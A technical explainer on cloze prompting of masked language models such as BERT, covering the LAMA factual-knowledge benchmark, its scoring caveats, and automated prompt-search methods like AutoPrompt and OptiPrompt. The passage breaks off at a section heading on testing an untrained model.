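# Cloze prompting of masked language models: getting task answers without fine-tuning, and what those answers measure

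## How a task becomes a sentence with a missing word

Cloze prompting gets answers from a masked language model, a neural network trained to predict hidden words from the text on both sides. The user rewrites a task as a sentence with a blank and takes the model's prediction for the blank as the answer. To ask where Dante was born, the user writes "Dante was born in [MASK]." and the answer is the word the model scores highest. [MASK] is the mask token, a special symbol that marks the missing word. The best-known masked language model is BERT, which Google researchers released in October 2018. RoBERTa (2019) and ModernBERT (2024) are later models in the same family.

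The method needs no examples of the new task, because the part of the model that fills blanks already exists when training ends, so it takes little extra work to use. This also made it attractive as a way to measure what a model has picked up from its training text, though researchers have disputed since 2019 how well it does so.

### The cloze test

The name comes from a language test, the "cloze procedure", which Wilson L. Taylor introduced in 1953 to measure how readable a text is. The tester deletes words from a passage at random or at regular intervals and asks people to restore them. If most people succeed, the text is easy. "Cloze" is short for "closure", the Gestalt psychology term for people's tendency to complete a familiar pattern with a gap in it. Taylor's example, which McKamey (2006) quotes in *Getting Closure on Cloze*, was "Chickens cackle and ___ quack", where almost anyone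 supplies "ducks". By 1956 Taylor was proposing to use the same scores to measure readers' comprehension.

Taylor deleted words mechanically and distinguished this from the ordinary sentence-completion exam, where the examiner picks each missing word to test a particular piece of knowledge. In the reading notes *Taylor, W. L. (1953). “Cloze Procedure”*, Matuschak quotes the passage and complains that later users of the word "cloze" have ignored this distinction. The complaint also applies to cloze prompting. BERT's training resembles Taylor's procedure because the blanks fall at random, but a cloze prompt is closer to the sentence-completion exam because somebody chooses both the sentence and where the blank goes.

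Testers never settled which abilities a correctly filled blank measures in people. In the studies that McKamey reviews, cloze scores correlated with reading comprehension at 0.80, but also with dictation at 0.82, with listening at 0.71, and with grammar and vocabulary at around 0.6. Some researchers scrambled the order of the sentences in a passage to find out whether people look beyond the sentence with the gap. Several found the scrambled version harder, and several found no difference. In McKamey's own study, 48 second-language students took nine tests, and grammar and reading predicted the cloze score while non-verbal reasoning did not.

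### How BERT learns to fill blanks

BERT processes text as tokens from a fixed vocabulary of 30,000 entries. A common word is usually one token, and a rarer word is split into several. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) cite Taylor's test as the inspiration for BERT's training task. Their program randomly picks 15 percent of the token positions in each stretch of text, and the model has to predict the original token at each of them. The program replaces 80 percent of the picked tokens with [MASK] and 10 percent with a random token, and leaves the remaining 10 percent unchanged, so about one in eight of all tokens becomes a mask.

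BERT uses the words on both sides of the one it predicts, so that word has to be hidden or the input would contain the answer. GPT-type models do not need masking because they predict each word only from the words before it. Devlin and colleagues chose the 80/10/10 split because they expected users to train BERT further on ordinary text, where [MASK] never occurs, and wanted to reduce the mismatch with the masked training text. Cloze prompting avoids this mismatch because its inputs contain [MASK], as the training text did.

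The training text was 800 million words of books and 2.5 billion words of English Wikipedia. The model was trained at the same time on a second task, deciding whether one sentence follows another in the original document. This task is not used in filling blanks, and RoBERTa was trained without it.

The prediction itself works as follows. The network turns the input into one vector (a list of numbers) per token and passes these vectors through a stack of layers, in each of which every position can draw on information from every other. The smaller version, BERT-base, has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers; BERT-large has 24 layers and vectors of 1,024. Let z be a text with one mask in it and h the vector that comes out of the last layer at the masked position. On top sits the word-prediction head, an output layer that holds a vector e(w) and a single number b(w) for each vocabulary word w.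 It gives every word a score:

M(w | z) = e(w) · h + b(w)

The dot stands for the inner product, which is large when the two vectors point the same way. A function called the softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

p(w | z) = exp(M(w | z)) / Σ exp(M(u | z)), with the sum running over every word u in the vocabulary

The exponential makes each term positive, and the division makes them add up to 1. Training adjusts all the model's weights, including the head's, to raise the probability of the original token. A word therefore gets a high probability at a blank if similar words tended to appear in similar contexts in the training text. Training does not directly reward words that make the sentence true.

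### Patterns and verbalizers

A fact about Dante already has the form of a sentence. Most tasks do not, and the rewriting needs some machinery, for which Schick and Schütze (2020), in *Exploiting Cloze Questions for Few Shot Text Classification and Natural Language Inference*, supplied terms that later work took over. A pattern P is a function that takes a task input x and returns a text P(x) with exactly one mask token in it. (Many papers say "template" instead.) A verbalizer v assigns to each label l of the task one word from the model's vocabulary, a different word for each label. These are the label words. The score of a label is then the score of its word at the mask:

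s(l | x) = M(v(l) | P(x))

A softmax over the labels turns these scores into probabilities:

q(l | x) = exp(s(l | x)) / Σ exp(s(k | x)), with the sum running only over the labels k of the task

The two softmax formulas look alike, but the first sums over 30,000 terms and the second over only a handful. An example with invented numbers shows the effect. The task is to decide whether a film review is positive or negative. The pattern appends "It was [MASK]." to the review, and the verbalizer assigns "great" to positive and "terrible" to negative. Suppose that for some review the model gives "great" a probability of 0.04 over the whole vocabulary and "terrible" 0.0054. Both numbers are small because many other words could fill the blank, such as "good", "fun", "okay", "long" and "released". Normalizing over just the two label words gives "great" 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.0054) = 0.88 and "terrible" 0.12,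 so the answer is "positive".

The restricted softmax discards more than 95 percent of the model's prediction. It keeps only the ratio between the probabilities of the two words, here about 7.4 to 1, which corresponds to a difference of 2 between their raw scores. If both words had been a thousand times less likely, the result would still be 0.88 and 0.12. The 0.88 therefore doesn't show whether the sentence worked as a request for a verdict. It also doesn't separate the effect of the review from that of the word, because "great" may be more common than "terrible" after "It was", whatever the review contains.

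Tasks with two input texts fit the same scheme. Entailment, also called natural language inference, requires deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Schick and Schütze put the mask between the two sentences, as in "Mia likes pie? [MASK], Mia hates pie." If the label words are "Yes" for agreement and "No" for contradiction, a model that gives "No" the higher probability has classified the pair correctly. Their paper swaps the two words, apparently by mistake. *Making Pre-trained Language Models Better Few-shot Learners* (Gao, Fisch and Chen, 2020) uses nearly the same pattern, with "Yes" for entailment, "Maybe" for neutral and "No" for contradiction.

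Fact prompts need no verbalizer, because the word in the blank is itself the answer. Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, treat a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as Dante, born-in, Florence. They wrote one template for each relation by hand, put the subject in and masked the object. By their definition, a model knows the fact if it predicts the object correctly. This is much harder than choosing between "great" and "terrible", because the model has to rank the right word above about 21,000 others, the vocabulary that all the models in their comparison shared. The usual measure is precision at one (P@1), the share of queries for which the top-ranked word is the expected one. When Petroni and colleagues gave BERT-large the sentence "Francesco Bartolomeo Conti was born in [MASK].", it ranked Rome first and the correct answer,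 Florence, second, each with a probability of about 0.17, and P@1 counts that as a failure.

The position of the blank affects which kinds of model can use a prompt. In their survey *Pre-train, Prompt, and Predict*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2021) use "cloze prompt" only for a text with the slot in the middle, and "prefix prompt" for one where the whole input comes before the slot. *The Prompt Report* (2024), a later survey, associates the first form with earlier models such as BERT and the second with modern GPT-style models. The Dante sentence would work with either kind of model, but the sentence about Mia would not work with one that reads from left to right, because the model would have to fill the blank before it reached the second half of the question.

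### One blank, one token

The word-prediction head gives a distribution over single tokens, so a prompt with one blank can produce "Florence" but not "New York". Label words must also be single tokens, which is a minor inconvenience when the experimenter can choose them. The restriction is more serious for facts, because the experimenter can't choose a different correct answer to fit the blank.

Petroni and colleagues kept only facts whose object is a single token, because decoding longer answers adds settings, such as how to search among combinations and how to correct for length, that would obscure the knowledge they wanted to measure. In one of their sources, a set of facts from Wikipedia, they dropped two of the five relations because most of the objects were too long. The test therefore contains only questions whose answers fit in one mask, and its scores can't be generalized to all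 facts. A prompt can include several masks in a row, but someone then has to decide how many to use and how to combine their scores.

### What the experimenter changes

Papers on prompting use procedures that differ considerably in how much help the model gets. The table compares these procedures with the older method, a classification head, which does not use a blank.

| Procedure | Use of labelled examples | Model's weights | Output layer |
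|---|---|---|---|
| Querying an unchanged model | None | Fixed | Word-prediction head |
| Searching for a prompt | To choose the wording or the label words | Fixed | Word-prediction head |
| Prompt-based fine-tuning | To train the model | Updated | Word-prediction head |
| Classification head | To train the model and the new layer | Updated | New layer with random starting values |

Only the first row is strictly zero-shot, meaning that the experimenter uses no labelled examples of the task and doesn't change the weights. Most of the confusion arises over the second row. In *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019) tried many wordings for each relation on a separate set of known facts and kept those that gave the most right answers. They left the model unchanged but used the known answers to choose the prompts. This kind of search can also produce prompts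 that aren't normal language. *Factual Probing Is [MASK]* (2021), which compares several kinds of prompt, lists for the citizenship relation both "[X] is a citizen of [MASK]" and a string that a search program found, "[X] m³ badminton pieces internationally representing [MASK]", where [X] stands for the person's name. Liu and colleagues remark that choosing prompts with labelled data is arguably not true zero-shot learning.

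The choice of template can change accuracy substantially, as Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2022) found in *What Makes Pre-trained Language Models Better Zero-shot Learners?*. They used a Chinese version of RoBERTa, without any training on the task, to sort online shopping comments into positive and negative. Half the comments were of each kind, so guessing would be right about 50 percent of the time. A template in which the model chose between "very pleased" and "not pleased" reached 73.12 percent accuracy, one with "very good" and "not good" reached 55.68 percent, and a deliberately irrelevant template about colours reached 50.49 percent. Someone with labelled comments can pick the first template and report 73 percent as the model's zero-shot accuracy, but someone without labels can't compare the templates this way. Lu and colleagues propose choosing the template whose completed text is the one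 to which the model assigns the highest probability, which requires no labels.

Prompt-based fine-tuning keeps the sentence with the blank, but trains the model on labelled examples, changing its weights so that the right label word becomes more likely. Pattern-Exploiting Training, the method for which Schick and Schütze devised their terms, works this way. Training may need only a few examples, and Gao and colleagues mostly use 16 per class. Even then, the resulting score reflects how fast the model learns from those examples as well as what it had learned beforehand.

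A classification head scores the labels directly instead of predicting a word. BERT puts a special token, [CLS], at the start of every input. For a task with K labels, Devlin and colleagues multiply the final vector at that token by a new table of weights with K rows, one per label, and apply a softmax to the K results. The new weights start as random numbers, and nothing links the row for "positive" to the word "positive", so the output is meaningless before training and the method has no zero-shot version. For a task with two labels, RoBERTa-large needs 2,048 new weights (two rows of 1,024), which Gao and colleagues consider hard to learn from, say, 32 examples. Prompt-based fine-tuning adds no new weights because it uses the vectors for "great" and "terrible" that are already in the word-prediction head, which carry whatever the model has learned about those words.

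### Errors in both directions

When a model gives the wrong word, it may lack the fact, or the sentence may have been a bad way of asking. Jiang and colleagues give the example of DirectX, a piece of Microsoft software. BERT completes "DirectX is developed by [MASK]" with "Intel" and ranks "Microsoft" second. The same model, with unchanged weights, completes "[MASK] released the DirectX" with "Microsoft". A test with only the first sentence would record the fact as missing.

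For this reason Petroni and colleagues describe their scores as a lower bound on the model's true ability, since a better prompt might reveal more. They defend using a single template by comparing the model to a conventional database, which also returns a result only when the user names the relation in the prescribed form. This comparison favors the test a little too much, because the database's documentation lists the prescribed form, while nobody knows in advance which wording will work for BERT.

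Larger and newer models are also sensitive to wording. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026), a study of multiple-choice tests, paraphrased only the wrong options and left the question and the correct option unchanged. On a set of school science questions, accuracy fell by about 12 to 13 percent for models of one, three and eight billion parameters, and frontier models showed the same behaviour.

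Correct answers are also open to doubt. In the largest set of facts that Petroni and colleagues used, the answers are very unevenly spread; for the relation "native language", more than half are French. Jiang and colleagues point out that this can lead to "deceptively high scores". A program that ignores the subject and always names the most common object for the relation gets 22.0 percent, against 32.3 percent for BERT-large with the hand-written templates. When Jiang and colleagues averaged the accuracy for each distinct object, so that French counted no more than any other language, the same program got 2.2 percent. BERT does not have the list of most common answers, but its training text has much the same skew. In *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021) masked the subject too, leaving sentences like "[MASK] was born in [MASK].", and the overall spread of answers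 remained similar for more than half of the relations. Petroni and colleagues had warned that BERT might answer correctly only because it had learned which names tend to occur together.

This weakens the lower-bound argument. A score is a lower bound on what a model knows only if the right answers come from knowledge. If some are guesses, the score can be too high as well as too low. Trying more prompts may not help. With a third wording, "DirectX is created by [MASK]", BERT again ranks "Microsoft" first, but with a probability of about 0.11 against 0.10 for "Intel". There are few large technology companies, so somebody who tries enough wordings will eventually find one that ranks the right company first, whether or not the model firmly associates it with the product.

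## The LAMA test: asking BERT for facts

Petroni and colleagues built a collection of fact questions called LAMA, for "LAnguage Model Analysis", to test whether a language model could serve as a knowledge base, a database that stores facts as triples and returns them on request. Filling such a database from text takes a chain of programs. One finds the names in a document, another works out which expressions refer to the same person or thing, a third links them to database entries, and the last decides which relation a sentence expresses. Some of these programs need labelled training data, someone has to choose the relations in advance, and mistakes in early steps cause more in later ones. A model that had learned facts by filling blanks in Wikipedia would not need this chain. Petroni and colleagues therefore queried two sizes of BERT and four other language models, all as released, and counted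 how many facts each could complete.

### Four sources of facts

Google-RE contains about 60,000 facts that people extracted from Wikipedia by hand. LAMA uses 5,527 of them, on places of birth, dates of birth and places of death. T-REx is much larger and broader. A program built it by matching triples from Wikidata, the public database that accompanies Wikipedia, to Wikipedia sentences, with a reported accuracy of 97.8 percent. LAMA takes 41 relations from T-REx, with at most 1,000 facts each, for a total of 34,039 facts.

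Hand-written templates turn the facts from both collections into sentences, and some templates fit their relation badly. *LAMA*, the dataset's page on the model and data hosting site Hugging Face, gives the template for "applies to jurisdiction", which links a law or public office to the territory it covers. The template is "[X] is a legal term in [Y]", where [X] is the subject and [Y] is the object. The fact linking the president of the French Republic to France becomes a claim that the president is a legal term in [MASK], and a person might well not understand the question.

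The third source, ConceptNet, is a database of common-sense relations, such as what things are for and what they cause. ConceptNet grew out of a collection of everyday sentences, so instead of writing templates, Petroni and colleagues looked up a sentence that contained both the subject and the object of a fact and masked the object. One prompt is "One of the things you do when you are alive is [MASK]", with "think" as the expected answer. The test uses 11,458 ConceptNet facts in 16 relations.

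The last source is SQuAD, a question-answering dataset. Petroni and colleagues selected 305 questions that make sense without the accompanying passage and rewrote each by hand, so that "Who developed the theory of relativity?" became "The theory of relativity was developed by [MASK]."

The blank always stands for the object. A question about the subject is possible only if the data contain the reverse relation, such as "contained by" beside "contains". Petroni and colleagues didn't mask the relation itself, because a relation usually takes several words and people can phrase it in many ways, so there is no single right answer.

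### Which words can compete

The six models had vocabularies of very different sizes. ELMo, an older model that reads text in both directions, had about 800,000 words, while BERT had about 30,000. Because a larger vocabulary contains more words that can outrank the right one, every model ranked only the roughly 21,000 words that all six shared, with capital and lowercase letters treated as different.

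This means that the facts in the test depend on which models are compared. *How Context Affects Language Models' Factual Predictions* (2020), a follow-up by the LAMA team, dropped about 15 percent of the facts to include RoBERTa, because its vocabulary lacked the answers. The paper advises against comparing RoBERTa's scores directly with BERT's. *BEAR* (Wiland, Ploner and Akbik, 2024) reports a far larger loss. In an average T-REx relation, the smaller RoBERTa splits the answers to 63 percent of the facts into several tokens. Part of the difference may arise because RoBERTa's tokenizer treats a word at the start of a text differently from the same word after a space.

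The single-token rule makes LAMA easier as well as narrower, because the words found in all the models' vocabularies are common ones. In their paper on *KAMEL*, a later set of fact questions, Kalo and Fichtel (2022) point out that the answers to most of LAMA's geographical questions are therefore countries or large, well-known cities, which are easier to predict than villages.

Some questions have several correct answers. Kenya has diplomatic relations with many countries, so a model should not lose a point for naming Tanzania when the triple under test contains Uganda. Petroni and colleagues therefore removed from the candidates, before ranking, all other objects that their data listed as valid for the same subject and relation. If the data list both countries, Tanzania is removed and can't lower Uganda's rank.

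Wiland and colleagues overstate the published procedure when they describe LAMA as counting every other true answer as an error. In their example, "Germany shares a border with [MASK]", the expected answer is "Poland" and "Denmark" is marked wrong. LAMA does filter out other true answers, but only those listed in its data. Kalo and Fichtel count 1,035 queries out of 31,479 with more than one listed answer, which seems very few given that 16 of the 41 T-REx relations allow many objects per subject.

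### The systems BERT had to beat

The simplest baseline always names a relation's most common object, as counted in the test's own answers. Its score is therefore the highest any program could get by giving the same answer to every question about a relation.

The second is a relation extractor, a program that reads a sentence and returns triples. Petroni and colleagues ran it on the Wikipedia sentences that express the test facts, built a small database from its output and looked up the answers there. One version matched names by their exact spelling and scored only 6.1 percent on T-REx. The other matched names using an oracle, a component with access to the right answers. If the extractor reads that Dante was born in Florence and recognises a birth, but picks out the wrong two names, the oracle version still returns Florence, because it replaces the names in any triple of the right relation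 from that sentence with the correct ones. Its score therefore shows how often the extractor recognised the relation, but gives little evidence of whether it found the right names.

For the SQuAD questions, Petroni and colleagues compared the language models with DrQA, a 2017 question-answering system trained on labelled examples. DrQA searches a large collection of documents for relevant articles and extracts the answer from them. The researchers restricted it to one-token answers to avoid giving the language models an advantage.

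### Scores

The table gives precision at one, in percent. For a source with several relations, the figure is the mean over those relations, so a relation with 50 facts counts as much as one with 1,000.

| Facts | Number | Most frequent object | Rival system | BERT-base | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-REx, all 41 relations | 34,039 | 22.0 | 33.8 (extractor with oracle) | 31.1 | 32.3 |
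| T-REx, one-to-one (2 relations) | 937 | 1.8 | 10.0 (same) | 68.0 | 74.5 |
| T-REx, many-to-one (23) | 20,006 | 23.9 | 33.8 (same) | 32.4 | 34.2 |
| T-REx, many-to-many (16) | 13,096 | 22.0 | 36.7 (same) | 24.7 | 24.3 |
| Google-RE | 5,527 | 4.4 | 7.6 (same) | 9.8 | 10.5 |
| ConceptNet | 11,458 | 4.8 | none | 15.6 | 19.2 |
| SQuAD | 305 | none | 37.5 (DrQA) | 14.1 | 17.4 |

On T-REx, BERT-large came within 1.5 points of an extractor that was given the relevant sentence and an oracle to correct its names. The four models other than BERT scored between 4.7 and 18.3. This result established the paper's reputation, and it was surprisingly good for a model that nobody had trained to answer questions. Petroni and colleagues suspected BERT had an advantage because it had processed more text, so they gave the extractor another 103 million words of Wikipedia articles, but this made no significant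 difference.

The average depends heavily on two one-to-one relations, though. In a one-to-one relation, such as "capital of", each subject has one object and each object one subject, and BERT-large got 74.5 percent of these right. Averaged over the other 39 relations, the scores are about 30 percent for BERT-large, 23 for the most frequent object and 35 for the extractor, so the near-tie between BERT-large and the extractor becomes a gap of five points. On many-to-many relations, BERT-large was only 2.4 points better than a program that ignores the subject, and slightly worse than the smaller BERT.

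The Google-RE score also averages over very different kinds of facts. BERT-large correctly named 16.1 percent of birthplaces and 14.0 percent of places of death, but only 1.4 percent of birth dates, less than the 1.9 percent scored by always giving the most common date. BERT-large still beat the extractor by 2.9 points on average.

DrQA got more than twice as many SQuAD questions right as BERT-large. The gap is much smaller under precision at ten (P@10), which counts a query as a success if the right word is among the top ten. BERT-large scores 57.1 percent on this measure and DrQA 63.5. On T-REx, the right object was in BERT's top ten in around 60 percent of cases and in its top hundred in 80 percent. Petroni and colleagues argue that another program, trained on top of BERT, could use a correct answer that ranks high without being first. That is reasonable, but a person who wants to know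 a fact would have to know the answer already to pick it out of ten words. For a question about a colour or a continent, ten words may include most of the possible answers.

Wiland and colleagues later wrote a replacement test, BEAR, with 7,731 facts. They write a complete sentence for each possible answer, rather than leaving a blank, and check whether the model scores the true sentence highest. To score a sentence with a masked model, they mask each token in turn and add up the tokens' log probabilities, so answers can be any length. Most questions have 25 or fewer possible answers, compared with 21,000 in LAMA, but BERT-large gets only 19.9 percent right, while random choice would get 4.7 percent. Wiland and colleagues attribute the difficulty mainly to spreading the answers evenly and removing subjects whose names give the answer away.

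### Near misses

Petroni and colleagues give a random sample of BERT-large's output, which shows what counts as a failure under P@1. The sample has one query for each of 23 T-REx relations. BERT-large ranked the expected word first in eight of the queries, about the same proportion as in the whole test. The probabilities below are converted from the logarithms in the paper.

| Sentence | Expected | Predictions and probabilities |
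|---|---|---|
| Gordon Scholes is a member of the [MASK] political party. | Labor | Labour 0.27, Conservative 0.20; Labor 0.06 |
| English bulldog is a subclass of [MASK]. | dog | dogs 0.74, breeds 0.11, dog 0.09 |
| Pope Clement VII has the position of [MASK]. | pope | cardinal 0.09, Pope 0.08, pope 0.07 |
| JDK is developed by [MASK]. | Oracle | IBM 0.14, Intel 0.10, Microsoft 0.08 |
| Hamburg Airport is named after [MASK]. | Hamburg | Hess, Hermann and Schmidt, each about 0.001; Hamburg slightly less |

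In the bulldog sentence, the model answered "dogs" instead of "dog". This is partly due to the template, because "a subclass of dogs" is better English than "a subclass of dog", and BERT is trained to predict the word that fits the sentence. In the sentence about Clement VII, "Pope" and "pope" together have a probability of about 0.16, well above "cardinal", but LAMA treats them as two different words and neither ranks first. The Scholes case is less clear. He was an Australian politician, and the Australian party spells its name "Labor". "Labour" could be that party in British spelling or it could be the British party, and the output doesn't show which.

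The last two rows are real mistakes. BERT's top five answers for the maker of the JDK, a kit for writing Java programs, are all computer companies, but the correct answer, Oracle, is not among them. Petroni and colleagues observe that BERT-large generally predicts an object of the right type even when the object is wrong. The question about what Hamburg Airport is named after contains the answer, but BERT still ranks personal names first, presumably because "named after" usually precedes a person's name.

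ConceptNet's questions often have no single right answer. For "Birds have [MASK]", the expected answer is "feathers", but BERT-large ranks "wings" first. For "Time is [MASK]", the expected answer is "finite", and the model's top three are "short", "passing" and "precious". Both count as failures under P@1. Of the ten ConceptNet queries in the sample, only "Ravens can fly" counts as a success. A person would probably do badly too. The 19.2 percent score on ConceptNet therefore doesn't measure the share of common-sense facts that BERT has learned.

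Models that write out their answers have a similar problem. In *Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models*, El Hamdani, Haffoudhi and colleagues (2025) asked the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 general-knowledge questions and scored the answers by exact match. It reached 32.3 percent on F1, which combines the share of given answers that are correct with the share of correct answers that are given. When they restricted the model to a list with one standard name for each possible answer, the score rose to 46.0 percent. They attribute the increase to knowledge that exact matching had hidden. Some of it must have another cause, because the list contains only objects of the relation in question and so also rules out many wrong answers. Asked what the Washington Square Arch is made of, the unrestricted model answered "marble", which was marked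 wrong, while the restricted model gave the expected "Tuckahoe marble", though the list may have supplied the word "Tuckahoe".

### What went along with success

BERT was trained on Wikipedia, so its training text probably included the sentences behind the Google-RE facts. But Petroni and colleagues cautioned that a high score does not mean that BERT succeeds "for the right reasons", since it might only have learned which names occur together.

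Petroni and colleagues also calculated how several properties of a T-REx query correlate with whether BERT-large answers it correctly. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match, and 0 would mean no relation. The highest correlation they report, 0.42, is with the log probability of the model's first prediction. Next are the similarity between the word vectors of the subject and object (0.31), the number of times the object occurs in the training text (0.20), and the number of words in the subject's name (0.12). The number of times the subject occurs in the training text has almost no correlation (−0.05).

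That last figure is odd if BERT learned facts by reading about people and places, because it should then do better on the subjects it had read about most. One would expect a model that works by association to do better when the object is common and when the subject and object have similar vectors, meaning that they appear in similar surroundings. The correlations are inconclusive, though, because they pool 41 relations of very different difficulty, which can hide a pattern within a single relation. Cao and colleagues and others later tested directly how much of the score comes from guessing based on names and answer frequencies.

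Petroni and colleagues conclude from the correlation of 0.42 that when BERT is confident, it is often correct. In *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026) checked whether confidence matches accuracy, so that answers given with 80 percent confidence are right 80 percent of the time. They used the BEAR questions and converted the scores of the candidate sentences into probabilities. BERT-large got 19.3 percent right, and its confidence was off by an average of 45 percentage points, mostly from overconfidence. ModernBERT-large got 22.0 percent right and was off by 40 points. OPT-350m, a left-to-right model with about the same size and accuracy as BERT-large, was off by 27 points.

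The two findings are compatible, since more confident answers can be right more often even when the confidence is far too high. Kissling and colleagues think masked models do worse mainly because their training never defines a probability for a whole sentence, so the BEAR method has to piece one together. If so, the result may not carry over to the probability at a single blank. Averaging over five wordings of each question reduced BERT-large's error to 20 points, which suggests that much of its misplaced confidence depends on the wording.

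### Knowing a fact, by one sentence or by several

LAMA counts a fact as known if the model correctly fills the blank in a sentence that expresses it. Different sentences can express the same fact, and LAMA's templates fix the wording arbitrarily. Petroni and colleagues found that another template did better for some relations and worse for others, so they call their scores a lower bound.

They also tested how much the wording matters. For up to 100 facts per relation, they took ten Wikipedia sentences that express the fact, masked the object in each and compared the ranks of the right answer. Both sizes of BERT were among the models whose rankings varied least, with the right word near the top on average. As they note, BERT was also among the models most likely to have seen these sentences in training, so its consistency may partly reflect memorization. Wiland and colleagues, who wrote new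 templates, found one much larger effect. When they replaced "The capital of [X] is [Y]" with "[Y] has its governmental seat in [X]", BERT-base's accuracy on capitals fell by about 80 percent, while the Llama 2 models lost no accuracy. A few countries have their government outside the capital, but far too few to explain the drop.

Whether LAMA's scores are a lower bound depends on how many sentences a model has to get right before it counts as knowing a fact. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) uses two definitions. A model "encodes" a fact if it can reproduce it in at least one of two tasks that begin with the original Wikipedia text leading up to it. It "knows" the fact only if it correctly answers all four questions about it, two asking for the object and two for the subject, each worded differently. If one success is enough, testing with a single template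 can only undercount facts, so LAMA's score is a lower bound as long as the right answers aren't guesses. If the model has to succeed with every wording, a single template can only overcount them, so the score is an upper bound.

The choice of definition makes a large difference even for strong models. On 2,150 facts, Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encode 95 to 98 percent, yet fail to recall 25 to 33 percent unless they can write out intermediate reasoning first. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) offers a reason the definitions give different results. It tracked individual facts through a model's training and found that a fact learned in one kind of task often did not carry over to another, and that different parameters could hold the same fact for different tasks. Such a model may have no single stored version of a fact for a template to retrieve.

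## Searching for better prompts, and the test with an untrained model

If LAMA's hand-written templates give only a lower bound on the factual knowledge in BERT, better prompts should raise that bound. Between 2019 and 2021, three methods for finding such prompts raised the P@1 of BERT-base on the T-REx facts from 31.1 percent to 39.6, then 43.3 and finally 48.6, without changing the model's weights. All three tuned their prompts on known facts from the same relations, whereas the hand-written templates needed none. An experiment on a model with random weights showed that part of the gain could come from these tuning facts rather than from BERT, even though they never included a subject-object pair from the test.

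### Mined and paraphrased sentences

BERT may have learned a fact from a sentence worded quite differently from the template, so Jiang and colleagues built LPAQA, a collection of alternative prompts for each relation. They gathered the prompts in two ways. In the first, called mining, a program finds Wikipedia sentences that contain both the subject and the object of a known fact and keeps the words between them, so "Barack Obama was born in Hawaii" becomes "[X] was born in [Y]". This fails for "The capital of France is Paris", where the important word, "capital", comes before both names. For such sentences the program traces the grammatical links between the two names and keeps the whole stretch they cover, which gives "capital of [X] is [Y]".

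The second way is to paraphrase prompts by machine translation. A translation model turns a prompt into seven German versions and each of these into seven English ones. The program then keeps the English versions with the highest round-trip probability. For example, "[X] shares a border with [Y]" can become "[X] adjoins [Y]".

Jiang and colleagues then tried up to 40 candidates per relation on a separate set of Wikidata facts, about 950 per relation. Using the most accurate prompt for each relation gave 34.1 percent on the test. To reach 39.6 percent they combined the prompts, giving each answer y for a subject x the score

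s(y | x) = Σ wᵢ log p(y | x, tᵢ), with the sum running over the candidate prompts tᵢ

The weights wᵢ are positive, add up to 1, and are trained to make the known answers as probable as possible. For "owned by", the prompt "[X] is owned by [Y]" got a weight of 0.485 and "[X] was acquired by [Y]" got 0.151. Because the formula adds logarithms, an answer is unlikely to be chosen if one heavily weighted prompt makes it very improbable.

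Some of the gains come from repairing bad templates. Replacing "[X] is affiliated with the [Y] religion" with "[X] who converted to [Y]" raised accuracy on religions by 60 points, from less than 1 percent. The first template's blank suits an adjective such as "Islamic", but the database lists nouns such as "Islam", which probably explains most of the difference. Changing "plays in [Y] position" to "plays at [Y] position" added 23 points.

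Other gains are less clear. When Jiang and colleagues counted every distinct answer equally, the paraphrased prompts that had reached 34.1 percent scored 22.8 percent, the same as the hand-written ones. The weighted combination gained 3.8 points on this measure, compared with 8.5 on the usual one. We would expect this pattern if many of the newly correct answers were common ones.

### Prompts built one token at a time

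LPAQA's prompts are mostly ordinary English. Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *AutoPrompt*, dropped that requirement. Their prompt consists of the subject, five or seven "trigger tokens", the blank and a full stop. The trigger tokens can be anything in BERT's vocabulary and are the same for every subject in a relation. They all start out as [MASK], and a program replaces them step by step:

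1. It runs a batch of known facts through BERT and computes the gradient at one trigger position. The gradient describes how the log probability of the right answers would change if the input vector at that position moved slightly in any direction.
2. It takes the inner product of this gradient with the input vector of every token in the vocabulary. The result estimates how much each token would help in that position, and the program shortlists the tokens with the highest estimates.
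3. Because the estimates are rough, it tries out each shortlisted token on a second batch of facts and keeps the best.

After many rounds, the program returns the prompt that did best on facts held out from the search. Shin and colleagues used up to 1,000 facts per relation, four fifths for the search and the rest for choosing the final prompt. Most of the facts came from the larger T-REx collection, and some came directly from Wikidata. Prompts with five trigger tokens scored 42.9 percent on the LAMA test, and those with seven scored 43.3 percent. Shin and colleagues concluded that BERT contains more factual knowledge than earlier estimates suggested.

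Most of the prompts are unreadable. For the relation between a sports player and the position they play, LAMA's template gets 0.5 percent right. The search found "[X] played colors skier ↔ defensive [MASK]", which gets 41.7 percent right. It scores higher because it makes BERT answer "midfielder" for more than 95 percent of players, and 41.7 percent of the players in the test are midfielders.

Shin and colleagues had tried to prevent this by barring the search from using proper nouns or any word that was an answer in the tuning facts. The prompt therefore could not contain "midfielder", but it evidently made the model favor that answer anyway. They acknowledge that when the tuning facts are unbalanced, the prompts often just make the most common answer more likely.

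### Prompts that are not words

BERT's vocabulary occupies only about 30,000 points in the space of possible input vectors, and a search confined to them has to jump from one to another. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, removed the restriction. Their method, OptiPrompt, places vectors V₁ to Vₘ around the subject and the blank and adjusts the numbers in them directly. For each relation it minimizes

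L = −(1/|D|) Σ log p(o | s, V₁, …, Vₘ), with the sum running over the tuning facts (s, o) in D

This is the usual training loss for a masked word, except that only the prompt vectors change and BERT's weights stay fixed. Zhong and colleagues used the facts Shin and colleagues collected, 800 per relation for tuning and 200 for checking. Five vectors with random starting values reached 47.6 percent, and starting from the hand-written template gave 48.6 percent. For citizenship, the template was "[X] is [MASK] citizen", so the vectors began as those of "is" and "citizen".

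The improvement does not extend to every kind of fact. On the two relations between countries or regions and their capitals, the hand-written templates scored 68.0 percent, LPAQA's best single prompts 65.0, AutoPrompt 58.0 and OptiPrompt 59.6. Zhong and colleagues suspect that few prompts work well for these relations and that a search can easily miss those few. But knowing the common answers also doesn't help with these relations, because hardly any capital occurs twice.

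### The same search on an untrained model

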